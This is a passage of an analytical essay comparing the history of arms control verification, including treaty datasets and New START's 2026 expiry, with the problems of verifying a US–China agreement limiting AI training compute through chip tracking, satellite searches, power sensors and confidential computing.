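| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. The team attributes the exceptions to politics, but its published summary includes no measure of politics, and some exceptions may have technical causes. The low score for the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, could equally reflect how hard biological weapons are to detect. Some of the scores are also odd. The Antarctic Treaty lets members inspect any station at any time, yet it scores below the Biological Weapons Convention,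 which has no inspectors.

The number of agreements over time gives some support to the technology-first position. Coe and Vaynman note that states made most arms control agreements after 1950, and conjecture that electronic communication and overhead photography made rivals easier to watch. But nuclear weapons also appeared in this period and gave governments a new reason to negotiate, and there were many more independent countries to sign treaties. Counting agreements by decade cannot separate these causes.

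Vaynman tests a political explanation in *Enemies in Agreement*. She finds about 225 agreements since 1713, more than the Uppsala data contain, partly because she includes peace treaties that imposed limits on a defeated country. She argues that agreements become more likely when domestic upheaval makes a government's intentions harder to predict, even if other countries don't believe the new leader is better. A country that had assumed its rival would cheat now sees some chance that it won't, and takes the risk of an agreement with strict monitoring. A country that had trusted its partner may want a formal agreement with light monitoring as a hedge.

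The INF Treaty fits this theory well. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The Soviets had been studying Reagan's own troubles. The 1963 treaty fits less well, because Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in power for more than two years.

It is also easy to find a political change before almost any treaty. About 56 per cent of the period between January 1953 and January 1993 fell within two years after a new leader took power in Washington or Moscow, so even if treaty dates had been random, more than half would have followed a recent change of leader. Vaynman's claim therefore depends on whether agreements were more common after upheavals than in calmer periods, which a list of successful treaties cannot show.

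### Why treaty counts can mislead

The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure the effect of monitoring. Suppose governments held 20 negotiations with good monitoring and reached ten treaties, and held 20 with poor monitoring and reached two. The success rates would be 50 and 10 per cent, and monitoring would seem to matter a great deal. But if the same treaties came from 50 negotiations with good monitoring and ten with poor monitoring, the success rate would be 20 per cent in both groups, and monitoring would seem to make no difference. A database of treaties would contain the same 12 agreements in either case. It leaves out the talks that failed and those that governments never started because they expected them to fail.

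Negotiators also tailor treaties to what they can check. A dataset will therefore contain many well-monitored limits even if monitoring rarely determined whether a treaty was made.

Wanting an agreement can also lead governments to pay for ways to verify it, as Nixon did with the Hexagon satellite. Good verification would then accompany agreement even if the governments' willingness had caused both. A simple comparison could also make inspections look harmful, because rivals that distrust each other demand strict verification, and their treaties may be more likely to collapse.

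A better dataset would record proposals and failed talks, along with what each side privately thought it could monitor. Coe and Vaynman do part of this by comparing the failed missile freeze with SALT I, and the first round of INF talks with the second. But the two cases in each pair also differed in other ways, including the military balance and the Soviet leadership.

### New START

New START is a case in which the governments already had a working inspection system. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could use methods developed under START I to check how many warheads a missile carried.

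In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some American experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on talks about weapons the treaty didn't cover. These included short-range nuclear weapons and the new types Putin had announced.

Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, after it had invaded Ukraine, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would still observe the limits. Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. This is a serious version of the transparency–security trade-off, because the same inspection is more dangerous when the inspectors' government is arming an enemy. But Russia also demanded a change in American policy before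 it would return to the treaty, and no inspection procedure could have met that demand.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement on what a successor might contain. Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. In August, Russia's Kommersant reported that Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two governments were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals.

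By October the Kremlin was calling for urgent talks. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, also said Moscow could not ignore British and French nuclear weapons. China objects to limits for a different reason. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China wants the other two to make substantial cuts first.

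The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no limits or timetable and does not mention verification. The day before, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment to dialogue, with clear instructions to begin, would be a significant outcome. The presidents made the commitment, but the declaration does not say who will talk or when.

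In public, the three governments disagree mainly about which countries and weapons to include, not about inspection. Verification problems probably did not prevent a simple extension of New START's limits. Washington could reasonably have objected that Russia's offer was hard to verify, because reports of the offer mention no inspections and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, but it gave a different reason.

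Verification would matter more in the wider agreement that Trump says he wants. Perkovich notes that past attempts to limit nuclear weapons with ranges below 500 km failed partly because nobody could reliably tell whether an aircraft carried nuclear or conventional weapons. China has never negotiated limits on its arsenal, so its officials have never hosted inspectors at nuclear missile bases. The United States and Russia have, but their inspectors last visited each other's bases in early 2020, and any new treaty would have to begin with a fresh exchange of data.

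## What an agreement on AI would have to verify

Daley compares AI with earlier arms control using a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every AI training run above a certain size, and promise not to carry out undeclared ones. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Both countries could still build more powerful AI, and each would only get warning of what the other was doing. The agreement would therefore restrict them less than a limit on missiles does, and would probably be easier to accept.

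Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, has proposed a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Either agreement would require answers to the same four questions.

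| Question | What a rival can learn from outside | What needs access | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where are the chips?** | Sales and ownership records | Counting chips, cameras, tracking from the factory | Inspections could start at once |
| **Are there secret data centres?** | Satellite images, intelligence | Visits to suspect sites, interviews with staff | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
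| **What are declared chips computing?** | Very little | Sensors, re-running work, features inside chips | Mostly early research |
| **Does the threshold still track capability?** | Published research, public models | Tests of unreleased models | Methods of testing are immature |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six "layers" of verification:

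- Security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do.
- Devices that read the data passing between chips.
- Sensors that measure chips from outside, combined with re-running some of the declared work.
- Programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers.
- Interviews with staff.
- The work of national intelligence agencies.

They think each layer could eventually check compliance on its own. The three that rely on people need the least preparation. Many people would know about a large project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more people and still stayed largely secret for years. Fewer people may also know about a project as AI takes over more of the research.

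### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), another MIRI report, recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. Future chips might also report their locations by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the delay in a chip's reply limits how far away it can be. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and today's chips may not protect such a key well enough from a determined government.

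New chips are easier to track than existing ones because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

Existing chips are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could find the owners of most of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That figure is little more than a guess, and even if it is right, a million chips is far more than a large training run needs.

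Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. An unplugged chip emits nothing, so inspectors verifying an AI agreement would depend on records and physical counts.

### Searching for secret data centres

Whether satellites are good enough depends heavily on the threshold. The table shows how long sites of different sizes, measured in H100s, would take to complete a run. An H100 is a common Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the table assumes that each achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

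| Chips at the site | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁷ | Could satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Usually |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Yes |

Published proposals would ban AI training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Satellites might be adequate to verify the highest limit, because any single site small enough to escape notice would take many years to exceed it. But a site that satellites would probably miss could exceed the lowest limit in a month. Seismologists in the test ban talks had the same difficulty, since they could identify large explosions long before they could identify small ones.

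A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The evidence that satellites can find such sites comes from a single image-classification program, which identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried to conceal it.

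Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as only a supplement to tracking chips and talking to people.

### Checking what declared chips compute

A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether it is training a new model or using an existing one to answer questions. Inspectors would have to establish that the chips did the declared work and nothing else.

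Inspectors could check the declared work by re-running random parts of it on computers that both sides trust. If an operator had falsified 5 per cent of a run, a random sample of 60 segments would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one. Some faked results can pass this check, so inspectors would need other tests too.

To find undeclared work, inspectors could estimate the chips' total computation from their power use, then subtract the work they had verified. They could rule out a violation only if the remainder was too small for one. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s and the estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent. That leaves the equivalent of 1,000 chips unexplained, enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month. The same error would hardly matter if the threshold were 10²⁷ operations. Baker and colleagues therefore think that external sensors suit agreements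 that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

The newest test of such a sensor is encouraging but small. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into one Nvidia chip. He recorded the chip doing permitted work, such as generating text, and fitted a program to flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in several ways. In a continuous day-long run, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

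A real data centre would be much harder to monitor. Kimpson used a tiny model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. If each of 10,000 chips had a sensor that raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be higher or lower, because Kimpson's chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless.

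The method depends on genuine recordings of the permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. Kimpson compares this with checking warheads against a template, where the hard part is making sure the template is genuine.

Features inside the chips would show more clearly what the chips are computing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a hostile government. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices could work with existing chips, although precise monitoring might take millions of them. Using one sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate. The most thorough devices for reading data sent between chips would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

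In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers would need less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. They thought most other methods needed years of research. Progress since then has been uneven. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how an operator could prove that a group of chips ran nothing undeclared. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), methods of proving how a model was trained still need research and development, and nobody has built a prototype of a system that would let several parties jointly authorise a training run.

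### Whether the threshold still tracks capability

Governments would limit training compute because they can measure it, but they care about what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within three or four years to cover the same models. Governments would then have to look for sites about a tenth as large.

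Something similar happened after SALT I limited missile launchers, when both sides put more warheads on each missile. The Americans could at least watch Soviet flight tests of the new missiles, but a rival might not notice a company testing a better algorithm, which can be done on far fewer chips than a full training run needs.

Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without another training run if it does more computing each time it answers a question. He still defends the threshold as a near-term warning sign, because a large run is fairly visible and takes time.

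Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting some research on algorithms, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions would face the worst problems of the biological weapons ban, since small teams can do the research and much of it has legitimate uses. Baker and colleagues instead accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They think verification could help governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build them.

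Inspectors could also test the models directly. But according to Scher and Thiergart, the science of evaluating AI is at an early stage, so inspectors might confirm they had tested the right model and still not know whether it was dangerous.

The parties would need a quick way to revise the threshold, because better sensors can't solve this problem. Past treaties suggest that this would be hard. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, added Novichoks to the treaty's lists only after the Salisbury poisoning.

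### How far the past is a guide

A large data centre, like a missile silo, is a fixed installation that a satellite can find. The work inside is hidden, like a warhead under a nose cone. However, START I inspectors only had to count warheads, which they could do with the covers on. Inspectors at a data centre would need to know what kind of work the chips were doing, and the same chips might serve a company's customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. Daley's comparison with a fermenter is therefore closer.

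There are also differences that make AI harder:

- **Ownership.** Governments owned the missiles they limited, but private companies run many of the leading AI projects. Chemical companies accepted inspectors, but AI companies probably have more in common with the biotechnology firms that opposed them.
- **Speed.** Negotiators spent years on most of the treaties in this history. An AI agreement could be out of date before they finished it.
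- **Copying.** American inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy an SS-20. A trained model is a set of files, and closing the data centre that produced it would not remove the copies.
- **Lasting advantage.** A country that cheated first might gain a lead that its rival could never close. Daley notes that a country expecting such a lead would have little reason to join an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how serious the last problem could be. In the earlier example, a deal saved 2 and successful cheating was worth 6, so detecting one attempt in six was enough to deter it. If success were worth 60, even certain detection would not be enough, because cheating would still have a one-in-ten chance of succeeding before anyone could respond. But if the other side could respond five times faster, each round of cheating would have only a 2 per cent chance of success and cost a fifth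 as much, and detecting about 58 per cent of attempts would be enough. An agreement on AI would therefore need monitors to detect a forbidden run before it finished.

Baker is more optimistic about the comparison with nuclear weapons. He found that the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans had no known major failures, although weaker early systems did. International inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear work before the Gulf War, for example, and governments then gave them more powers. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI development would be no harder than those that nuclear inspectors managed. The preparations he recommends are:

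- Secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data.
- A limited verification system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to.

His rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

The advice to start small is well supported, since the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The record of success is weaker evidence, because undiscovered failures would not appear in it. Baker also relied on security features inside chips, but the later RAND paper, on which he was lead author, found severe problems with them.

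### Better monitoring and better spying

Even if these methods worked, governments might refuse them for fear of what else they would reveal. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that new technology can make agreements either easier or harder, depending on how it affects three things:

- What a country can see without its rival's permission. Better satellites make agreements easier because they would be watching anyway.
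- How far the inspected country can control what a device collects, and confirm that the limits are real.
- How easily countries can hide their activities. Better concealment makes inspectors ask for more access.

A simple current sensor should do well on control, provided the operator can confirm that it measures nothing else. A device that reads the data passing between chips is much more worrying because it might be used to steal the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect the design of such devices and physically limit what they can transmit. But publishing the details of a monitoring system could also help a country deceive it.

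Daley argues that better monitoring can even reduce the chance of agreement. AI can help analysts detect a forbidden run, but it can also help them extract secrets from data that once seemed harmless. A series of reports confirming compliance might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power use and hiring, the reports might show when its next model is due. The inspected country must also worry about what future AI could learn from stored data. If it shares less as a result, the cycle of doubt and demands for more access begins again.

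This is plausible, but Daley gives no evidence of how strong the effect would be, and the history is mixed. Soviet officials complained that the X-ray machine at Votkinsk showed too much, yet the inspections continued. The effect is probably strongest for digital records, which analysts can store and combine indefinitely.

### Proving compliance without showing the work

With an ideal method, inspectors would learn only whether a run complied. Mathematicians call this kind of proof "zero-knowledge", and physicists have explored similar ways to confirm that two warheads match without revealing their design.

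The nearest existing technology for AI is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips. Each side supplies encrypted data, and the chip runs a program that both have approved and attaches a digital signature to the answer. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project with Anthropic to test AI models confidentially.

These methods could greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security for a company's most valuable secrets, its model and training data. They would do less to hide where data centres are or how much computing a country has. That may be tolerable. Baker notes that the superpowers eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

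The main difficulty is trusting the equipment. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. The information barrier in the Trilateral Initiative raised the same problem.

Baker and colleagues propose a simpler alternative in which both sides guard a small group of computers. The inspectors would provide the machines and make sure nobody tampered with them, while the inspected country would control everything that left the room. The two sides would not have to trust the security features of each other's chips, but they would have to agree on how much of the declared work to re-run on these computers.

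## Whether to build AI verification before governments want an agreement

Paying for AI verification now could decide whether governments get an agreement later. Past agreements mostly had to wait until governments wanted them, and better sensors probably won't make the United States and China want to limit AI. If they never want to, nobody will use the sensors for a treaty. But governments sometimes change their minds, and they may then need a way to check compliance sooner than engineers can build one.

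### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the two governments will come to want an agreement. In that case, usable verification has a 60 per cent chance of being ready if engineers start early, and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. If an agreement requires both, starting early raises its chance from 4 per cent to 12 per cent.

| | Governments want an agreement | Verification is ready | Chance of agreement |
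|---|---|---|---|
| **No early work** | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| **Early work** | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| **Early work that also makes governments more willing** | 25% | 60% | 15% |

Early work adds 8 percentage points in the second row, which assumes that better monitoring doesn't make governments more willing to agree. If early work also raises willingness to 25 per cent, it adds 11 points. The historical cases are better evidence for some of these inputs than for others.

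| Input | What the cases suggest |
|---|---|
| Governments want an agreement: 20% | A guess. Governments do change their minds, but no dataset records how often they don't. |
| Ready without early work: 20% | Mixed evidence. Seismologists met Washington's 1963 standard several years too late, but engineers built the X-ray machine for Votkinsk after the INF Treaty was signed. |
| Ready with early work: 60% | The direction is well supported, but the number is a guess. Test ban negotiators in the 1990s could adopt a network that scientists had already tried out. The Trilateral Initiative still had unsolved problems after six years. |
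| Extra willingness: 5 points | Weak evidence. Satellites let Washington stop demanding inspectors, but better seismology did not bring a full test ban. |
| No agreement unless verification is ready | Often false. Governments have dropped terms they could not check, or signed anyway. |

The last assumption matters a great deal. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so governments that badly wanted an agreement could send inspectors to data centres. Suppose they would reach one without ready verification half the time. The chance of an agreement is then 12 per cent without early work and 16 per cent with it, so early work adds 4 percentage points instead of 8.

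Whether 4 points are worth paying for depends on what an agreement would achieve. They are worth a lot of money to someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction, and nothing to someone who thinks a treaty would only hold back a useful technology.

### Reasons to start early

Some verification work is slow, and Scher and Thiergart list what has to begin early, including computing centres that both sides trust, chips that can run finished models but not train new ones, and protection of model weights against theft. Tracking chips is probably the most urgent task, because investigators will later have to find every chip that a company sells without a record, and a government can't recover the missing information by spending more in a crisis.

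Political openings can also be short. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to keep talking to China about AI, but the team seemed uninterested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that changed within weeks in the spring of 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly.

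Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, makes a similar prediction in an interview with Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He expects that an AI accident will kill many people and that Trump will then meet Xi to make sure China stops. He thinks a formal treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also thinks the United States lacks the technology to verify compliance with a quicker deal.

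However, some past openings lasted years. The INF negotiators had more than two years after Gorbachev came to power, and the chemical weapons negotiators had about five after Moscow accepted challenge inspections, which was long enough to work out new procedures. In 1963, by contrast, only five weeks passed between Khrushchev's offer of a limited test ban and the signing of the treaty. Early work on AI verification is most valuable if the next opening is that short.

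Building verification tools early could also affect what governments limit. In a crisis today, satellites and inspectors could confirm that a large data centre had shut down, but not what a running one was computing. Negotiators might have to choose between closing data centres and leaving them uncontrolled. Better tools would let companies keep serving customers while they stopped training new models. David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that this would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely. He is a blogger who does not claim to be an expert, but the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground tests, supports part of his argument.

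Joint technical trials would build contacts between experts as well as equipment. Daley wants laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists to start testing before governments' positions harden, perhaps in unofficial exercises that each country runs in parallel. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, although he thinks AI researchers would need much shorter cycles than its two decades. There may now be suitable partners in China. Seth Center, who led the American delegation to AI talks with China in 2024, says more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously now than did then, according to WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). But the contacts that seismologists made through the Group did not bring their governments back to the test ban talks, so the benefit of such contacts is probably modest.

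Finally, some of the tools would be useful without a treaty. A government could use them to enforce its own rules on AI companies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could check how foreign buyers use its chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. In the example, these benefits would still arise in the 80 per cent of cases where governments never want an agreement.

### Objections and replies

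**Building verification early takes money and attention from building political will.** In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya wants many more people to work on verification. But Cankaya concedes that governments currently lean towards faster AI development, and that the mere possibility of verification is not expected to change this. Perhaps campaigners should persuade governments first.

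In the example, though, a campaign that did nothing to prepare verification would have to raise willingness from 20 to 60 per cent to improve the chance of an agreement as much as early technical work does. The two kinds of work also help each other. An extra percentage point of willingness adds 0.2 points to the chance of an agreement if verification has a 20 per cent chance of being ready, and 0.6 points if it has a 60 per cent chance. They don't always compete for the same people either, since an engineer who designs power sensors may not be much use as a lobbyist. They compete more for officials who understand both AI and China, because there are few of them.

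**Opponents of an agreement will use verification research to delay it.** They can always ask governments to wait for more research, and researchers may find new ways to cheat, as they did with decoupling. Daley expects some demands for verification to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

But not knowing how well verification works also helps opponents of an agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that people who call a slowdown unworkable already tend to stress the technical problems of monitoring it. Daley proposes testing ways to cheat, using scenarios agreed in advance, disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the sensitive work. This would make it harder to raise a new technical doubt whenever an agreement came close, although he accepts that verification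 would still be political.

The amount of delay that would cancel the benefit depends on the assumptions. In the original example, early work would do more harm than good only if it pushed willingness below about 7 per cent. If governments could manage without ready verification half the time, a fall from 20 to 15 per cent would be enough.

**Building verification early looks like spying, or like a way to contain China.** IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help. Satellites played this role in SALT I, which is a good precedent. But a chip that reports its location could enforce American export controls as easily as it could enforce a treaty. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries,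 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold China back, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

Baker and colleagues add that careless verification could concentrate power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement that works through the chips. Daley considers it a matter of guesswork whether a country facing a hostile government could check everything a device collected, kept and passed on. Chinese scientists would have more reason to trust devices they had helped design, which is another argument for joint trials.

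**It creates false confidence.** Baker notes that early nuclear inspections missed secret sites because they concentrated on declared ones. AI verification could fail in the same way. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The system records the data passing between chips and re-runs some of their work. Even if the pilot works perfectly, it will not show that anyone can monitor a whole country. A government that thought it did might sign an agreement its rival could easily break.

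The best protection is to pay people to try to defeat each verification system and to tell governments how often they succeed. An incomplete system can still be useful if everyone knows its gaps, and governments can strengthen it later, as they did with nuclear inspections.

**Researchers may be preparing for the wrong agreement.** Much of their work concerns limits on large training runs, but in November Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, which no sensor in a data centre could check. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement.

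Baker and colleagues reply that verifying many different rules starts with the same step, establishing which models, data and code a data centre used. The history of seismology supports this claim, because the methods scientists developed for a full test ban also helped to monitor the 150-kiloton limit. But that step would not help to verify a promise about military commanders, and researchers should not assume that the first agreement will be about training.

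### Which work to do first

The cases support doing inexpensive work that would be useful under many agreements. Keeping records of chips is the clearest example, because delay makes it harder. Another is practice inspections, which governments could hold at data centres, as they once did at chemical plants, without a treaty or a new invention. They would learn which secrets an inspector could see and how to protect them.

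Joint trials and attempts to defeat the sensors come next. Both take longer to arrange, but they would address the kind of doubts about equipment that the Trilateral Initiative left unresolved.

There is less support for manufacturing millions of sensors to enforce one threshold, because governments may choose a different one and the threshold may soon be out of date. The cases also don't suggest waiting for a perfect method that reveals nothing except compliance, since INF inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles.

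### The politics at the end of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers and others signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for tools to pace AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter called for international coordination in building these tools, and that AI companies wanted a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI signatories, compared the coming growth in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Axios also calls building AI data centres the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, which gives investors a strong reason to oppose a slowdown.

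On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei had also advocated blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China, and Chinese state media called his proposed slowdown a ploy to delay China's AI development. The Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* quotes Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai. Jiang doubted that the two governments would agree on concrete joint steps and thought that doing so "might also need some accident or crisis".

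The United States and China did agree to keep talking. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. It said the next exchange would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government confirmed both but called the dialogue an "AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the November summit in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would share methods of testing AI and set up direct alerts for serious incidents.

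Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that, besides their understanding on military decisions, Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

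None of the subjects the governments have announced for the dialogue requires either side to limit its AI or let anyone check it. The dialogue still goes further than the 2024 talks, in which the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Center thinks China's leaders now speak more openly about risk and are more confident because their companies have several capable models. But he warns that Beijing may let the Americans worry about safety while it sells Chinese models around the world.

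American public opinion may be moving faster than the president. Two thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

### Who pays for the research

Verification research is still a small field. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers building the technology. A workshop in May, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. Longview Philanthropy apparently supported it, since its logo appears with the hosts' logos in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Much of the other published work comes from universities and think tanks. Private firms, including Amodo and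 a startup called Lucid Computing, have begun to build prototypes.

Governments seem to play a small part so far, although the UK AI Security Institute has run its pilot with Anthropic. IFP wants the American government's AI standards centre to lead a consortium with industry to build test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends research programmes at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, which ran Vela, and prizes paid for by philanthropists.

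Much more money is available for other kinds of AI safety. In October NVIDIA promised British researchers $250 million of computing over five years to work on the safety and security of AI agents. None of the projects it named concerns treaty verification.
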